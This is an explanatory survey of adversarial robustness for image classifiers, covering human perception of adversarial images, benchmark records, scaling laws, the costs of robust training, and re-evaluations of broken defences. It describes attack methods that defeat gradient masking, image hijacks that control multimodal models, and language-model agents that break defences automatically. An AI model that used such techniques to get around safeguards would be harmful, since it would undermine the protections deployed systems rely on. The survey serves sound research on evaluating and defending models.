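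### Small changes that sway people

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether images altered to fool neural networks also fool people. They altered each photograph to fool ten networks at once, because such images are more likely to fool a system the attacker cannot inspect. To make the networks more like people, they added a first layer that imitates the blur of human vision away from the centre of gaze.

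Thirty-eight people then saw the photographs for 63 or 71 milliseconds each, followed by a burst of random patterns. They pressed a button to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The ℓ∞ limit on the changes was 32/255, four times the usual limit on CIFAR-10. The changes were visible, but Elsayed and colleagues judged that a person with unlimited time would still give the right answer.

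Visible changes might cause mistakes by spoiling the picture, so the experiment included a control in which each change was turned upside down. People made more mistakes with the real attack than with the control. In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, people might have to choose between cat and dog after seeing an aeroplane altered towards "dog" with a budget of 40/255. Their choices were biased towards the class the attack targeted.

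Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, found that people were also influenced by much smaller changes, with longer viewing. In one task, people saw two altered copies of a picture and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. They picked the copy altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel value had changed by more than two levels out of 255. But the bias in this forced choice was slight, and people could still see clearly what the picture showed, whereas an undefended network may label the same kind of picture wrongly with high confidence.

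Other researchers disagree about how similarly people and networks respond to adversarial images. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the label a network gives to an adversarial image, even one that looks like television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* attributes much of this agreement to the choice of images and possible answers. When its experiments controlled for these, agreement fell to near chance. This criticism applies less to Elsayed and colleagues, because their flipped control used the same possible answers and nearly the same changes to the images.

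Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo reported a stronger effect in 2023. They designed small image changes to fool a network, then showed the changed images to people. Changes designed against ordinary networks barely affected what people reported seeing. Changes within the same limits but designed against adversarially trained networks often altered it drastically, and could steer people towards a chosen class. Part of people's apparent robustness in earlier tests therefore came from the weakness of the attacks.

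### How far people count as an existence proof

If people are accurate and robust, a robust classifier is possible, because the brain is one. Elsayed and colleagues argue that proof that the brain resists some class of attacks would show that a mechanism for resisting them exists. They add that if the brain were proven not to resist them, that might be a reason to stop trying to make each model robust and instead design systems that stay secure when a model fails.

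Researchers can't attack a person the way they attack a network, because PGD needs the gradient of the loss at every step and nobody can compute one for a brain. Estimating the gradient by changing one value at a time would require a person to make 3,072 judgements for a CIFAR-10 picture. At three seconds each, one step would take about two and a half hours, and a ten-step attack would take more than a day. Even this is optimistic, because a tiny change to one value would almost never alter a person's answer.

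Attacks that use only a model's answers are also not feasible to run on people. Square Attack can query a model 5,000 times about a single picture and receives detailed scores each time. In Elsayed and colleagues' experiment, each person completed between 140 and 950 trials across many pictures and gave only a button press per trial.

All the human evidence therefore comes from attacks designed against stand-ins for human vision. Researchers would not accept such evidence as proof that a network was robust, because a better stand-in can produce a much stronger attack, as it did in the work of Gaziv and colleagues.

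Whether small changes can fool people also depends on how the correct label is defined. Elsayed and colleagues count an answer as wrong if it differs from the label people gave the unaltered picture, and they assume that a small change leaves the true class the same. But if a change made everyone see a dog instead of a cat, even after a long look, it would be natural to say that the picture now shows a dog. If people's considered judgement determines the label in this way, a small change can fool an individual in a hurry but not people in general.

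Human vision is still good evidence against the most pessimistic view. The changes that reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0% accuracy leave most pictures easy for a person to recognise, so the pictures themselves don't make those errors unavoidable. But people may rely on eye movements and the many feedback connections in their visual system, whereas the networks in Elsayed and colleagues' experiment process a still picture in a single pass. Human vision therefore doesn't show that current kinds of network can be equally robust, or that any classifier can withstand every change within a given budget.

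### Answers that should have changed

A classifier can also be too stable. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues made small changes to pictures that altered the true label, as judged by people, but not the model's answer. This failure, the reverse of the usual adversarial example, is often called excessive invariance. They found that training a model to resist ordinary adversarial examples can make excessive invariance worse. They also found it in certified models, whose certificates then guaranteed answers that had become wrong.

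The cause is that a norm measures how much the numbers change, which is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. Here are four changes to an MNIST picture, which has 784 values between 0 (black) and 1 (white):

| Change | ℓ∞ size | ℓ2 size | What people see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn one black pixel in the corner white | 1.0 | 1.0 | The same digit |
| Close the open top of a 4 with seven white pixels | 1.0 | 2.6 | A 9 |
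| Move every value 0.1 towards grey | 0.1 | 2.8 | The same digit, slightly faded |
| Turn every value to 0.5 | 0.5 | 14 | No digit |

Under the ℓ2 norm, fading the 4 is a larger change than turning it into a 9. A classifier that keeps its answer for every change up to the size of the fading must therefore call the new 9 a 4. Under the ℓ∞ norm, fading is correctly ranked as the smaller change, but a stray white pixel wrongly counts as twice as large a change as erasing the digit.

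A smaller budget avoids the contradiction but excludes harmless changes that a classifier should withstand. If the ℓ2 budget is 2, the classifier may answer "9" when the top of the 4 is closed, but it also need not recognise the slightly faded 4 as a 4. No single budget in this norm includes every harmless change and excludes every change of label.

The measured distances between pictures don't determine which budget to use either, because they only give an upper limit. The closest two MNIST training pictures with different labels are 0.737 apart in ℓ∞ distance, so an attacker with a budget above about 0.37 can make them identical by changing both. People may see a different digit well below that limit.

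It is less clear whether this already matters at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) describes showing a lecture audience two pictures attacked within that budget. Most of the audience mistook a house for a road and a sea for a mountain, as the network had. Fort suggests that some successful attacks change what a picture shows, so counting them all as failures understates a model's robustness.

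The evidence for this is thin, since it consists of two pictures and a short list of possible answers, and Fort co-authored the defence under attack. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* warns that a short list can produce agreement by itself. But if Fort is right about even a few per cent of pictures, a classifier could reach 100% robust accuracy at that budget only by disagreeing with people.

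A measure of similarity based on human judgement would fit the problem better than a fixed norm. People cannot judge every possible change, so a model would have to learn the measure from examples. An attacker could then look for changes that the model wrongly scores as small.

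## How far robust training has come and what it costs

Human vision suggests that classifiers could be much more robust than undefended networks are. On CIFAR-10, robust training has closed much of that gap since 2018. The leading model on the public leaderboard classifies about 74% of test pictures correctly under every attack tried. But training it took far more computing than training an ordinary classifier, and it makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures than the best ordinary classifiers.

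### The CIFAR-10 record

These are the main steps in the record at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, as listed by RobustBench:

| Year | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| – | Ordinary network, no defence | 94.78% | 0% |
| 2018 | Adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | With extra unlabelled pictures | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Larger network, extra pictures | 91.10% | 65.87% |
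| 2023 | 50 million generated pictures | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Clean accuracy rose along with robust accuracy, so these gains didn't come from giving up clean accuracy. Progress has slowed, however. Robust accuracy rose by about 22 points between the 2018 and 2020 entries, but by only 8 points in the next four years.

Some of the improvement came from better training methods. The 2018 entry used a network called WideResNet-34-10 and only the original 50,000 training pictures. The best later entry with the same network and no added pictures, from 2022, reaches 58.04%, a gain of 14 points. (WideResNets are a family of convolutional networks, and the two numbers give the depth and the width.)

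Additional training images helped about as much. In 2020, the larger WideResNet-70-16 reached 57.14% robust accuracy when trained on the original images and 65.87% when trained with extra ones. In 2023, the same design reached 70.69% with 50 million generated images.

### The 75.28% claim

One model scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, higher than any in the table. Amini and colleagues built it in *MeanSparse* (2024) by adding an operation, after training, to the network that scores 73.71%. The output of each unit in a network varies around an average from picture to picture. The operation removes small variations and keeps large ones. If a unit's average is 2.0 and the cut-off is 0.1, an output of 2.05 becomes 2.0, while 2.5 stays as it is. Amini and colleagues found that the operation hardly affects accuracy on ordinary pictures but greatly weakens adversarial changes.

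The operation also makes the network harder to attack with gradients. Within the flattened range, a slight change to the input doesn't change the output, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. An adaptive attack can get around this by running the network unchanged but calculating the gradients through a smoother substitute for the operation. RobustBench lists the results of such an attack for two CIFAR-10 models and one model on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

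| Network | Without MeanSparse | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2024 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 2023 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, 2023 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The whole gain disappears in all three cases, so there is no longer any evidence that MeanSparse makes networks stronger. RobustBench therefore ranks the 75.28% model second, behind the network it came from. The results don't prove that MeanSparse makes networks weaker, since the versions with it faced an extra attack designed for them.

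The higher figure is still used. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the RobustBench leaderboard in July 2026 and named the MeanSparse model the most robust, because the survey used only AutoAttack scores. An early version of the RobustBench site, *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*, argued that researchers could estimate robustness accurately without adaptive attacks if they restricted which models they accepted. MeanSparse met the restrictions, but AutoAttack still overestimated robustness by about two points for the best CIFAR-10 model and three for the other.

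### A newer result outside the leaderboard

Bunzel also found that the leaderboard's most recent model dates from 2024. Wu, Song and colleagues have since reported a higher score elsewhere, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025). Their model reached 74.97% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.76% on clean images. It replaces the WideResNet with a vision transformer, which cuts a picture into patches and uses attention to relate them.

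Vision transformers had done poorly on small datasets because they need a lot of data. In one test, Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on different mixtures of original and generated pictures. Raising the share of generated pictures from zero to 90% increased its accuracy under a 40-step attack from 56.9% to 73.8%, and its accuracy on unaltered pictures from 77.2% to 94.4%.

Longer training improved robustness more than a larger network did. After 2,000 passes, the large transformer scored 72.17% under AutoAttack, less than a point above the small one. After 10,000 passes, the large transformer reached 74.97%. If one pass means 50,000 images, as is usual on CIFAR-10, the full run took about 43 hours at the reported speed on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips.

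This is the highest credible figure so far, but Wu and colleagues measured it themselves and it is not on the leaderboard. The network is a standard design without an added operation like MeanSparse's, so there is less reason to suspect hidden gradients. Even if the figure is correct, it is only 1.3 points above the 2024 record.

### A scaling law for robustness

Bigger networks and more pictures have raised the record for years. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the 73.71% model, tried to work out how far this could go. They did 238 training runs with eight WideResNets of 6 million to 316 million parameters, each trained on between 5 million and 100 million generated pictures.

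The pictures came from seven versions of image generators. The standard measure of a generator's quality is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID, which compares the statistics of generated pictures with those of real ones. A perfect generator would score 0, and the seven versions ranged from 1.65 to 35.54.

Bartoldson and colleagues then fitted a formula to the loss on attacked test pictures. With N for the number of parameters, D for the number of training pictures and F for the FID, it comes to

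$$L = \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B\,(1+F)^{k}}{D^{b}} + E\,(1+F)^{m}$$

The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor on the loss that remains even with an infinitely large network and unlimited pictures, although better pictures lower it. The floor is 0.56 for a generator with an FID of 1.76 and 0.48 with perfect pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues convert the latter to a robust accuracy of about 90%.

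The formula works well within the range of the experiments. It accurately predicted the loss for two generators that were not used to fit it. According to the formula, the network and the training set should grow at about the same rate, so ten times as much computing is best spent on a network about three times as large and about three times as many pictures. The 2023 record with WideResNet-70-16 had used too large a network and too few pictures. Guided by the formula, a network with 79 million parameters instead of 267 million reached 71.59% with the same amount of computing, compared with 70.69% for the earlier record.

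The forecast is less secure because it extends far beyond the data. Matching human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest AI chips of the time. By their estimate of about 7,822 × N × D operations per training run, their smallest run took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations and their largest about 2.5 × 10²⁰. They therefore fitted the law over a thousandfold range of computing and extended it by a further factor of about four billion.

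The prediction also depends on the shape of the formula. A simpler method in the same paper fits a curve with no floor to the lowest loss reached at each level of computing. For the generator with an FID of 1.76, it predicts a loss of 0.50 at 10²⁵ operations. Under the main formula, the loss with that generator can't fall below 0.56 with any amount of computing. Both fit the existing runs reasonably well, so the runs alone can't show that robust accuracy will level off at 90%. They do give good reason to expect slow progress from scaling alone, at least for WideResNets with current training methods.

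In 2023, Debenedetti and colleagues studied how robustness scales and concluded that more compute alone is not enough (*Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*). Bartoldson and colleagues describe that study as smaller than theirs. It also didn't account for the quality of the training images, so its results can't distinguish a limit of training from a limit of the image generator.

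### Pictures that people also get wrong

A floor in the loss could mean that the attacks make some pictures impossible to classify correctly. Fort's evidence was two pictures, but Bartoldson and colleagues had already tested this possibility on a much larger set. Their best model failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures under AutoAttack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, a language model that also accepts pictures as input, labelled the attacked versions of all 2,629. The three people also rated their confidence as high or low, and then labelled the unaltered versions.

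The human raters labelled about 64% of the attacked pictures correctly on average, 25% lower than their accuracy on the unaltered versions. GPT-4 got 44% right. Bartoldson and colleagues called a picture valid if at least two of the four raters labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 pictures were valid and 727 were invalid.

In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. In these pictures, the attack had in effect changed the object into a different one. The other invalid pictures no longer showed anything clearly.

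| | All 10,000 pictures | Without the 727 invalid ones |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 73.71% | 79.49% |
| People (estimated) | 90.46% | 96.46% |

The figures for people are generous because they assume that people would have correctly labelled all 7,371 attacked pictures that the model got right. The raters never saw those pictures. The rise from 90.46% to 96.46% is also partly circular, because the raters' own answers were used to choose which pictures to remove. A class's average mark would rise in the same way if the teacher deleted the questions that most pupils got wrong.

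The test also put the people at a disadvantage because the 2,629 pictures were harder than average. The model's clean accuracy was 93.68%, so it got 632 test pictures wrong before any attack. Three raters from a single research team are also too few to show how well people in general would do. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge that the study was small, and they put some of the pictures online as a quiz.

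The study is still good evidence that the usual budget allows some changes that alter what a picture shows. If all 727 pictures are unrecognisable, no classifier limited to what people can see could score much above 93% on this version of the test. But those pictures account for only 28% of the model's failures. The other 1,902 failures were on pictures that at least some raters could recognise, so most of the gap between 74% and 100% is a weakness of the model.

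The predicted plateau of 90% may be close to the human score of 90.46% only by coincidence, because the human score depends on which network was attacked. Gaziv and colleagues found that attacks on robust networks mislead people more, so attacks on a better model might produce more invalid pictures and a lower human score. The benchmark would also be hard to repair by deleting a fixed list of pictures, because an attack on another network may spoil different ones.

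Bartoldson and colleagues report preliminary signs that attacks during training also create invalid pictures. If so, adversarial training sometimes teaches a network to call a picture a horse when it no longer looks like one. They recommend attacks that must keep the original object recognisable.

### The cost in computing

Each step of adversarial training costs about nine times as much as an ordinary one. Bartoldson and colleagues calculated this by counting in forward passes, where one forward pass means running the network once on a batch of pictures:

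- An ordinary step needs one forward pass, plus a backward pass to find the gradient for the weights, which costs about two. That makes 3.
- Each attack step needs a forward pass and a cheaper backward pass that finds the gradient only for the picture. Ten of these cost 20.
- TRADES, the training method they used, adds one forward pass before the attack and two after it. The final backward pass costs 4 because it covers both the attacked picture and the original.

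The total is 27, compared with 3 for an ordinary step. The earlier ratio, based on eleven gradient computations, is slightly higher because it was calculated as if each one took the same amount of compute.

The number of training steps increases the computing much further. The 73.71% model processed 500 million pictures during training, while an ordinary run of 200 passes through CIFAR-10 processes 10 million. For a network of the same size, the robust run therefore takes about 450 times as much computing, not counting the computing needed to generate the 300 million synthetic pictures. Training the model to sort tiny pictures into ten classes took more than 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that training Llama 7B, a language model with 6.7 billion parameters, took about 4 × 10²².

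Adversarial training adds computation only while the network is being trained. In use, the network needs no more computation than an ordinary one of the same size, whereas randomised smoothing has to run the network on thousands of noisy copies of each input. The scaling law also implies that developers can halve the size of the network and get the same robustness by training it for longer, which takes only about 10% more training computation. The smaller network then needs less computation each time it is used.

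### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust training usually report a model's clean accuracy without saying what an ordinary model would achieve. Bunzel compared the two for 186 defended models on four of the RobustBench leaderboards. The table shows averages, and the last two columns give the clean accuracy lost, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Lost against the best ordinary model | Lost against the same architecture |
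|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.79% | 76.36% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.49% | 53.44% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.61% | 32.12% | 29.5 | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.12% | 46.69% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

Someone who chooses a robust classifier today gives up the amount in the fourth column, because they could use the best ordinary model instead. The last column is a better estimate of the loss from robust training itself, although the two models compared there may also differ in training data and settings.

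The last column covers only models for which Bunzel found a published ordinary accuracy for exactly the same architecture. That leaves 9 models on the ℓ2 benchmark and 10 on CIFAR-100. For 94 others, Bunzel substituted a related architecture, which is risky. The substitute baseline for the top CIFAR-100 model works out to 95.34%. This looks like a mistake, because *VanillaBench* gives that figure for the substitute network on CIFAR-10, and the typical matched baseline on CIFAR-100 is 80.75%. With substitutes included, the average loss on CIFAR-100 is 17.5 points, which is probably too high.

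The averages include old models, and recent ones lose less clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the average clean accuracy of robust models rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for 2024. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under the ℓ∞ norm average 93.65% clean accuracy, 5.9 points below the best ordinary model. They misclassify an average of 6.35% of clean pictures, nearly thirteen times the best ordinary model's 0.5%.

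Whether robustness is worth the lost accuracy depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose an ordinary classifier gets 99.5% of normal CIFAR-10 pictures right and no attacked ones, while the 2024 record holder gets 93.68% of normal pictures and 73.71% of attacked ones right. If all mistakes are equally bad, the robust model is better overall once attackers alter more than about 7% of the pictures. On CIFAR-100, the threshold for the best robust model is about 33%. A user who fears one disastrous mistake more than many trivial ones would switch to the robust model at a much lower attack rate.

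MixedNUTS, a 2024 method, reduces the loss of clean accuracy by mixing the outputs of a robust classifier and an ordinary one without further training. On CIFAR-100, it raises clean accuracy from 75.22% for the most robust single network to 83.08%, while robust accuracy falls from 42.66% to 41.80%. However, it requires running two networks. At least part of the usual loss therefore comes from how people train and combine networks, and better methods can recover it.

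### ImageNet and larger models

Robustness results on ImageNet normally use half the CIFAR budget, 4/255. The highest AutoAttack score in Bunzel's survey is 62.12%, for a large transformer with MeanSparse added. The best score before MeanSparse was 59.56%. That lower figure is safer to rely on, because an adaptive attack removed the whole MeanSparse gain on all three CIFAR networks in the earlier table.

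Much larger training sets have produced a bigger improvement. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) introduced AdvXL, a form of adversarial training that needs less compute, and used it to train a very large vision transformer on DataComp-1B, a set of more than a billion captioned web images. The model beat the previous ImageNet record under the ℓ∞ norm by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56%, the new score is about 71%. The same approach raised the ℓ2 record by 14.2 points and the record under the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, by 12.9.

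This is a much larger step than any on CIFAR-10 since 2020, and it suggests that scaling can still improve robustness on large photographs. It doesn't contradict Bartoldson and colleagues' law, which they fitted only to WideResNets on CIFAR-10 and say needs testing on other data and architectures. However, AdvXL's developers reported the result themselves, and the top ImageNet score in Bunzel's survey of the leaderboard is well below it.

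Models that take both pictures and text are harder to make robust. Bailey and colleagues showed in *Image Hijacks* (2023) that adversarial pictures can control what such models do at runtime, so an attacker can aim for many things besides a wrong label. The defender also has to start from a model that already took a lot of compute to train. A ninefold increase in compute per training step would raise the total for a model like Llama 7B from 4 × 10²² operations to about 3.6 × 10²³. Bartoldson and colleagues infer from the modest record on CIFAR-10 that making the largest general-purpose models robust may be impractical, or even impossible. The AdvXL result is a reason to doubt that it is impossible, at least for the part of the model that processes pictures.

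## Whether defences hold against attackers who know them

A robust accuracy figure covers only the attacks that someone has tried, and an attacker who studies a defence may find a stronger attack. Since 2018, independent researchers have repeatedly attacked published defences with full knowledge of how they work, and many of these defences lost most of their claimed robustness. Adversarially trained networks have kept much more of theirs.

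### How a defence can hide its errors

Most strong attacks follow the gradient of the loss. A defence can make that gradient useless to an attacker without increasing the size of the input change needed to cause an error. Researchers call this gradient masking.

Suppose a classifier rounds every pixel value to the nearest multiple of 16 before processing a picture. The gradient is then zero, as in MeanSparse's flattened ranges, so the classifier would look almost perfectly robust under PGD. But an attacker who can change each value by eight levels can do as much damage as without the rounding. Raising a value of 100 by eight changes its rounded value from 96 to 112, while raising 90 by eight has no effect because 90 and 98 both round to 96. About half of all rounded values change by 16 and the rest don't change, so the average change is still eight.

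*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* describes three ways a defence can obscure the gradients that attackers use. Some defences include a step with no useful gradient, such as rounding. Others add randomness, so the gradient changes each time. Others run such a long chain of calculations that the gradient vanishes or explodes. An attacker can get around all three by using a smooth substitute for the step without a useful gradient, averaging over many random draws, or rewriting the problem to avoid the long chain.

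Gradient masking can also arise without any of these features. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports pronounced masking in fully differentiable models.

### The re-evaluations of 2018 and 2020

"Obfuscated Gradients", by Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Their developers claimed, without proof, that all nine withstood white-box attacks. Seven relied on hidden gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly.

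One of the six defences randomly resized and padded each picture before classifying it. Its designers had said it was "computationally impossible" for an attack to account for every possible random choice. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner instead averaged the gradient over a sample of the choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to 0%.

By 2020, nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, compared with about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked 13 defences from leading conferences to see whether this testing had made defences stronger. Using existing techniques, they substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13, in most cases to that of an undefended model. Often the designers had tested their defence with an attack that had worked on an earlier one, without adapting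 it to their own.

The table shows some CIFAR-10 results from both studies, all at the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, PixelDefend uses an image generator to clean the picture, and ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the picture. The last two rows show versions of a defence that uses a separate adversarially trained detector for each class.

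| Defence | Earlier test | Re-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding, 2018 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| PixelDefend, 2018 | 46% | 9% |
| ME-Net, 2019 | 35% | 15% |
| The same with adversarial training | 50% | 32% |
| Detectors checking an ordinary classifier, 2020 | 30% | 11% |
| Detectors used as the classifier, 2020 | 55% | 37% |

Thermometer encoding and ME-Net both made adversarial training less effective. Adversarial training alone gave about 50% accuracy under attack in the 2018 study and over 40% in the 2020 one. The hidden gradients probably also weakened the attacks used in training, so the networks never learned to resist strong ones.

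The detectors failed for a different reason. The designers' attack wasted much of its perturbation budget trying to fool every wrong detector at once, when fooling the one for the predicted class was enough. Tramèr and colleagues thought at first that the designers had done everything right and that the defence would hold.

We can't infer from these studies what share of all defences would fail. Tramèr and colleagues picked defences to illustrate different ideas, not at random, although they reported every defence they picked. The designers of 12 of the 13 confirmed that the new results were accurate.

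### The ensemble defence of 2024

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence called Ensemble Everything Everywhere. It makes several copies of a picture at different resolutions and adds noise and other random changes. It then takes predictions from several layers of the network, not just the last, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax.

CrossMax is meant to stop a few fooled layers from deciding the answer. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the layer's highest-scoring class gets 0, and then shifts each class's scores so that its highest score across the layers is 0. Each class's final score is its third-highest across the layers. Suppose three of five layers score a picture 5 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", while an attack makes the other two score it 0 for "cat" and 20 for "dog". Averaging the scores would make the answer "dog", by 9.2 to 3. Under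 CrossMax, "cat" gets 0 and "dog" gets −3, so the answer is still "cat".

The defence's designers claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 at the usual ℓ∞ budget without adversarial training, and higher robustness with it. The defence needed only one pass through the network, and the claimed accuracy had held up under AutoAttack. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the network classify it as "cat", cat-like features appeared. Robust networks had shown the same behaviour, which suggested that the defence's gradients were meaningful.

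Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its designers' code and attacked it in increasingly well-adapted ways:

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| Longer PGD | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Designed with a plain average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
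| Also averaging over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| With further standard refinements | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Better of two adapted attacks on each picture | 10.9% | 13.6% |

Replacing CrossMax with an average while designing the attack lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy more than any other step beyond AutoAttack. The altered pictures also fooled the full defence, so CrossMax had made errors harder for the attack to find without removing them. One reason may be that each class's final score comes from a single layer, so the gradient gives little information about how to fool the other layers.

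Zhang and colleagues tested only 100 pictures, so each figure has a margin of error of up to about ten points, but a fall from 62% to 11% is far too large to be due to chance. They couldn't test the larger or adversarially trained models that produced the designers' best figures, because those weren't public.

Fort's objection that some attacks change what a picture shows can't explain most of the drop either. Bartoldson and colleagues judged about 7% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures invalid for their best model. The share may be higher for this defence, but it would have to be around half to explain the 51-point drop.

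An earlier version of the re-evaluation mistakenly used changes up to ten times larger than the budget allowed, because each stage of the attack measured its changes from the previous stage's output instead of the original picture. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

### Defences that kept most of their accuracy

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner could not invalidate the claims for the two defences in their study that didn't hide gradients, both of which used adversarial training. One of them, a network by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under the study's attacks. RobustBench, which tests networks with the later and stronger AutoAttack, lists a 2018 adversarially trained network at 44%, so AutoAttack seems to have lowered the figure by only a few points.

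The leading models of 2021 held up even better under an additional attack. Croce and colleagues list the top three CIFAR-10 entries with accuracies of 66.58%, 65.88% and 64.64% under AutoAttack, and the extra attack lowered these figures by at most 0.06 percentage points. The models' developers ran the extra attack themselves, so this is weaker evidence than an outside test. But the networks of Mądry and colleagues and those trained with TRADES are public, and researchers routinely try new attacks on them.

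These models all classify a picture in one ordinary pass, without rounding, random choices or an inner search, so an attacker can follow their gradients. Their robustness comes from training their weights against a fairly strong attack. Their scores can still fall a little. Talluri describes an attack by Guo and colleagues that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

Certified defences also hold against attackers who know them, provided the changes stay within the stated set and the software is correct. Talluri reports that a test called SoundnessBench found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

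Defences that use diffusion models to clean pictures show why the proof matters. In 2025, Kassis and colleagues found that their robustness collapsed when the attacker calculated the gradients correctly and sampled enough of the randomness. Taking a majority vote did not prevent this. The certified smoothing system of 2022 also used a diffusion model, but its guarantee comes from counting votes and does not depend on hiding a gradient.

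Nobody has published an independent attack on most of these uncertified defences, so Zhang and colleagues go beyond the evidence when they write that all of them have eventually been broken except those based on adversarial training. A 2025 count found just over thirty peer-reviewed defences that had been shown to be ineffective, while an automated search found 1,652 papers that might propose a defence. Still, enough defences have failed that it is reasonable to doubt a new one until outsiders have tried and failed to break it.

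### Whether AI systems can do the re-evaluation

Both figures come from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether language-model agents can break defences without human help. It includes 51 implementations of defences from 46 research papers and 24 simplified versions written for a self-study course. An agent gets a defence's code and 1,000 pictures, which it must alter within a fixed limit. The defence counts as broken if its accuracy on the altered pictures is less than half its accuracy on the originals.

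In the first version of the study, the best single agent used the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 research defences, or 21%. It failed mostly at the early stages, getting only 31 defences running in a usable form and obtaining gradients from 22. When a defence hid its gradients, the agent never correctly identified a fix.

The later version, by Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), reports that the newer Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the defences in their original research code, and that the strongest group of agents combined broke 37%. The combined agents broke 87% of the simplified defences, so much of the difficulty seems to come from working with messy research code. In the first version of the paper, no agent broke any of the 16 defences written for an outdated version of the software library TensorFlow.

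A score of 37% could understate the agents' ability, because some of the other 63% of the defences may be too robust for anyone to break by this standard. For example, the 2018 adversarially trained network on RobustBench would count as unbroken, because its robust accuracy of 44.04% is just above half its clean accuracy of 87.14%. The benchmark gives no score for human experts on the same 51 defences. Some agents' training data may have included published attacks, although giving agents the attack papers directly did not help much.

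Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks. They were referring to fixed tools such as AutoAttack, which they found only partly successful on two defences that they broke completely by hand. Unlike those tools, an agent can read the code and revise its attack, and the 2025 results show that it can do part of the job. Those scores are more than a year old, and in 2026 *Claudini*, by Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, reported that an AI agent had discovered attacks on language models that significantly outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

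Automated attacks have made it cheap to expose defences that were never robust. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $0.51 per defence and broke roughly one research defence in eight, so each success cost about $4, not counting the graphics card. This doesn't show that anyone can break the 73.71% CIFAR-10 model for $4. That model took more than 10²¹ operations to train and keeps well over half its clean accuracy under every attack tried. Designers can use the same agents before they publish, but they have to rule out every attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

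### What a sound evaluation requires

A sound evaluation starts after the designers have fixed every detail of the defence. The evaluators then design an attack for its weakest parts. If the designers change the defence, the evaluators have to design a new attack. Tramèr and colleagues warn against using their own attacks as templates, because someone can build a weak defence that stops any one attack. They recommend keeping attacks simple, since every extra part can introduce an error.

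The threat model shouldn't artificially limit the attacker's computation. If a defence makes an attack take ten seconds instead of one, but the attack still fools the classifier on the same pictures, the classifier is no more robust.

Some results show that the attack itself is failing. "Obfuscated Gradients" lists several warning signs:

- A one-step attack does better than a many-step attack.
- An attack that can only query the model does better than one that also uses its gradients.
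- Random guessing finds errors that the gradient attack misses.
- A larger budget doesn't lead to more errors.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some pictures.

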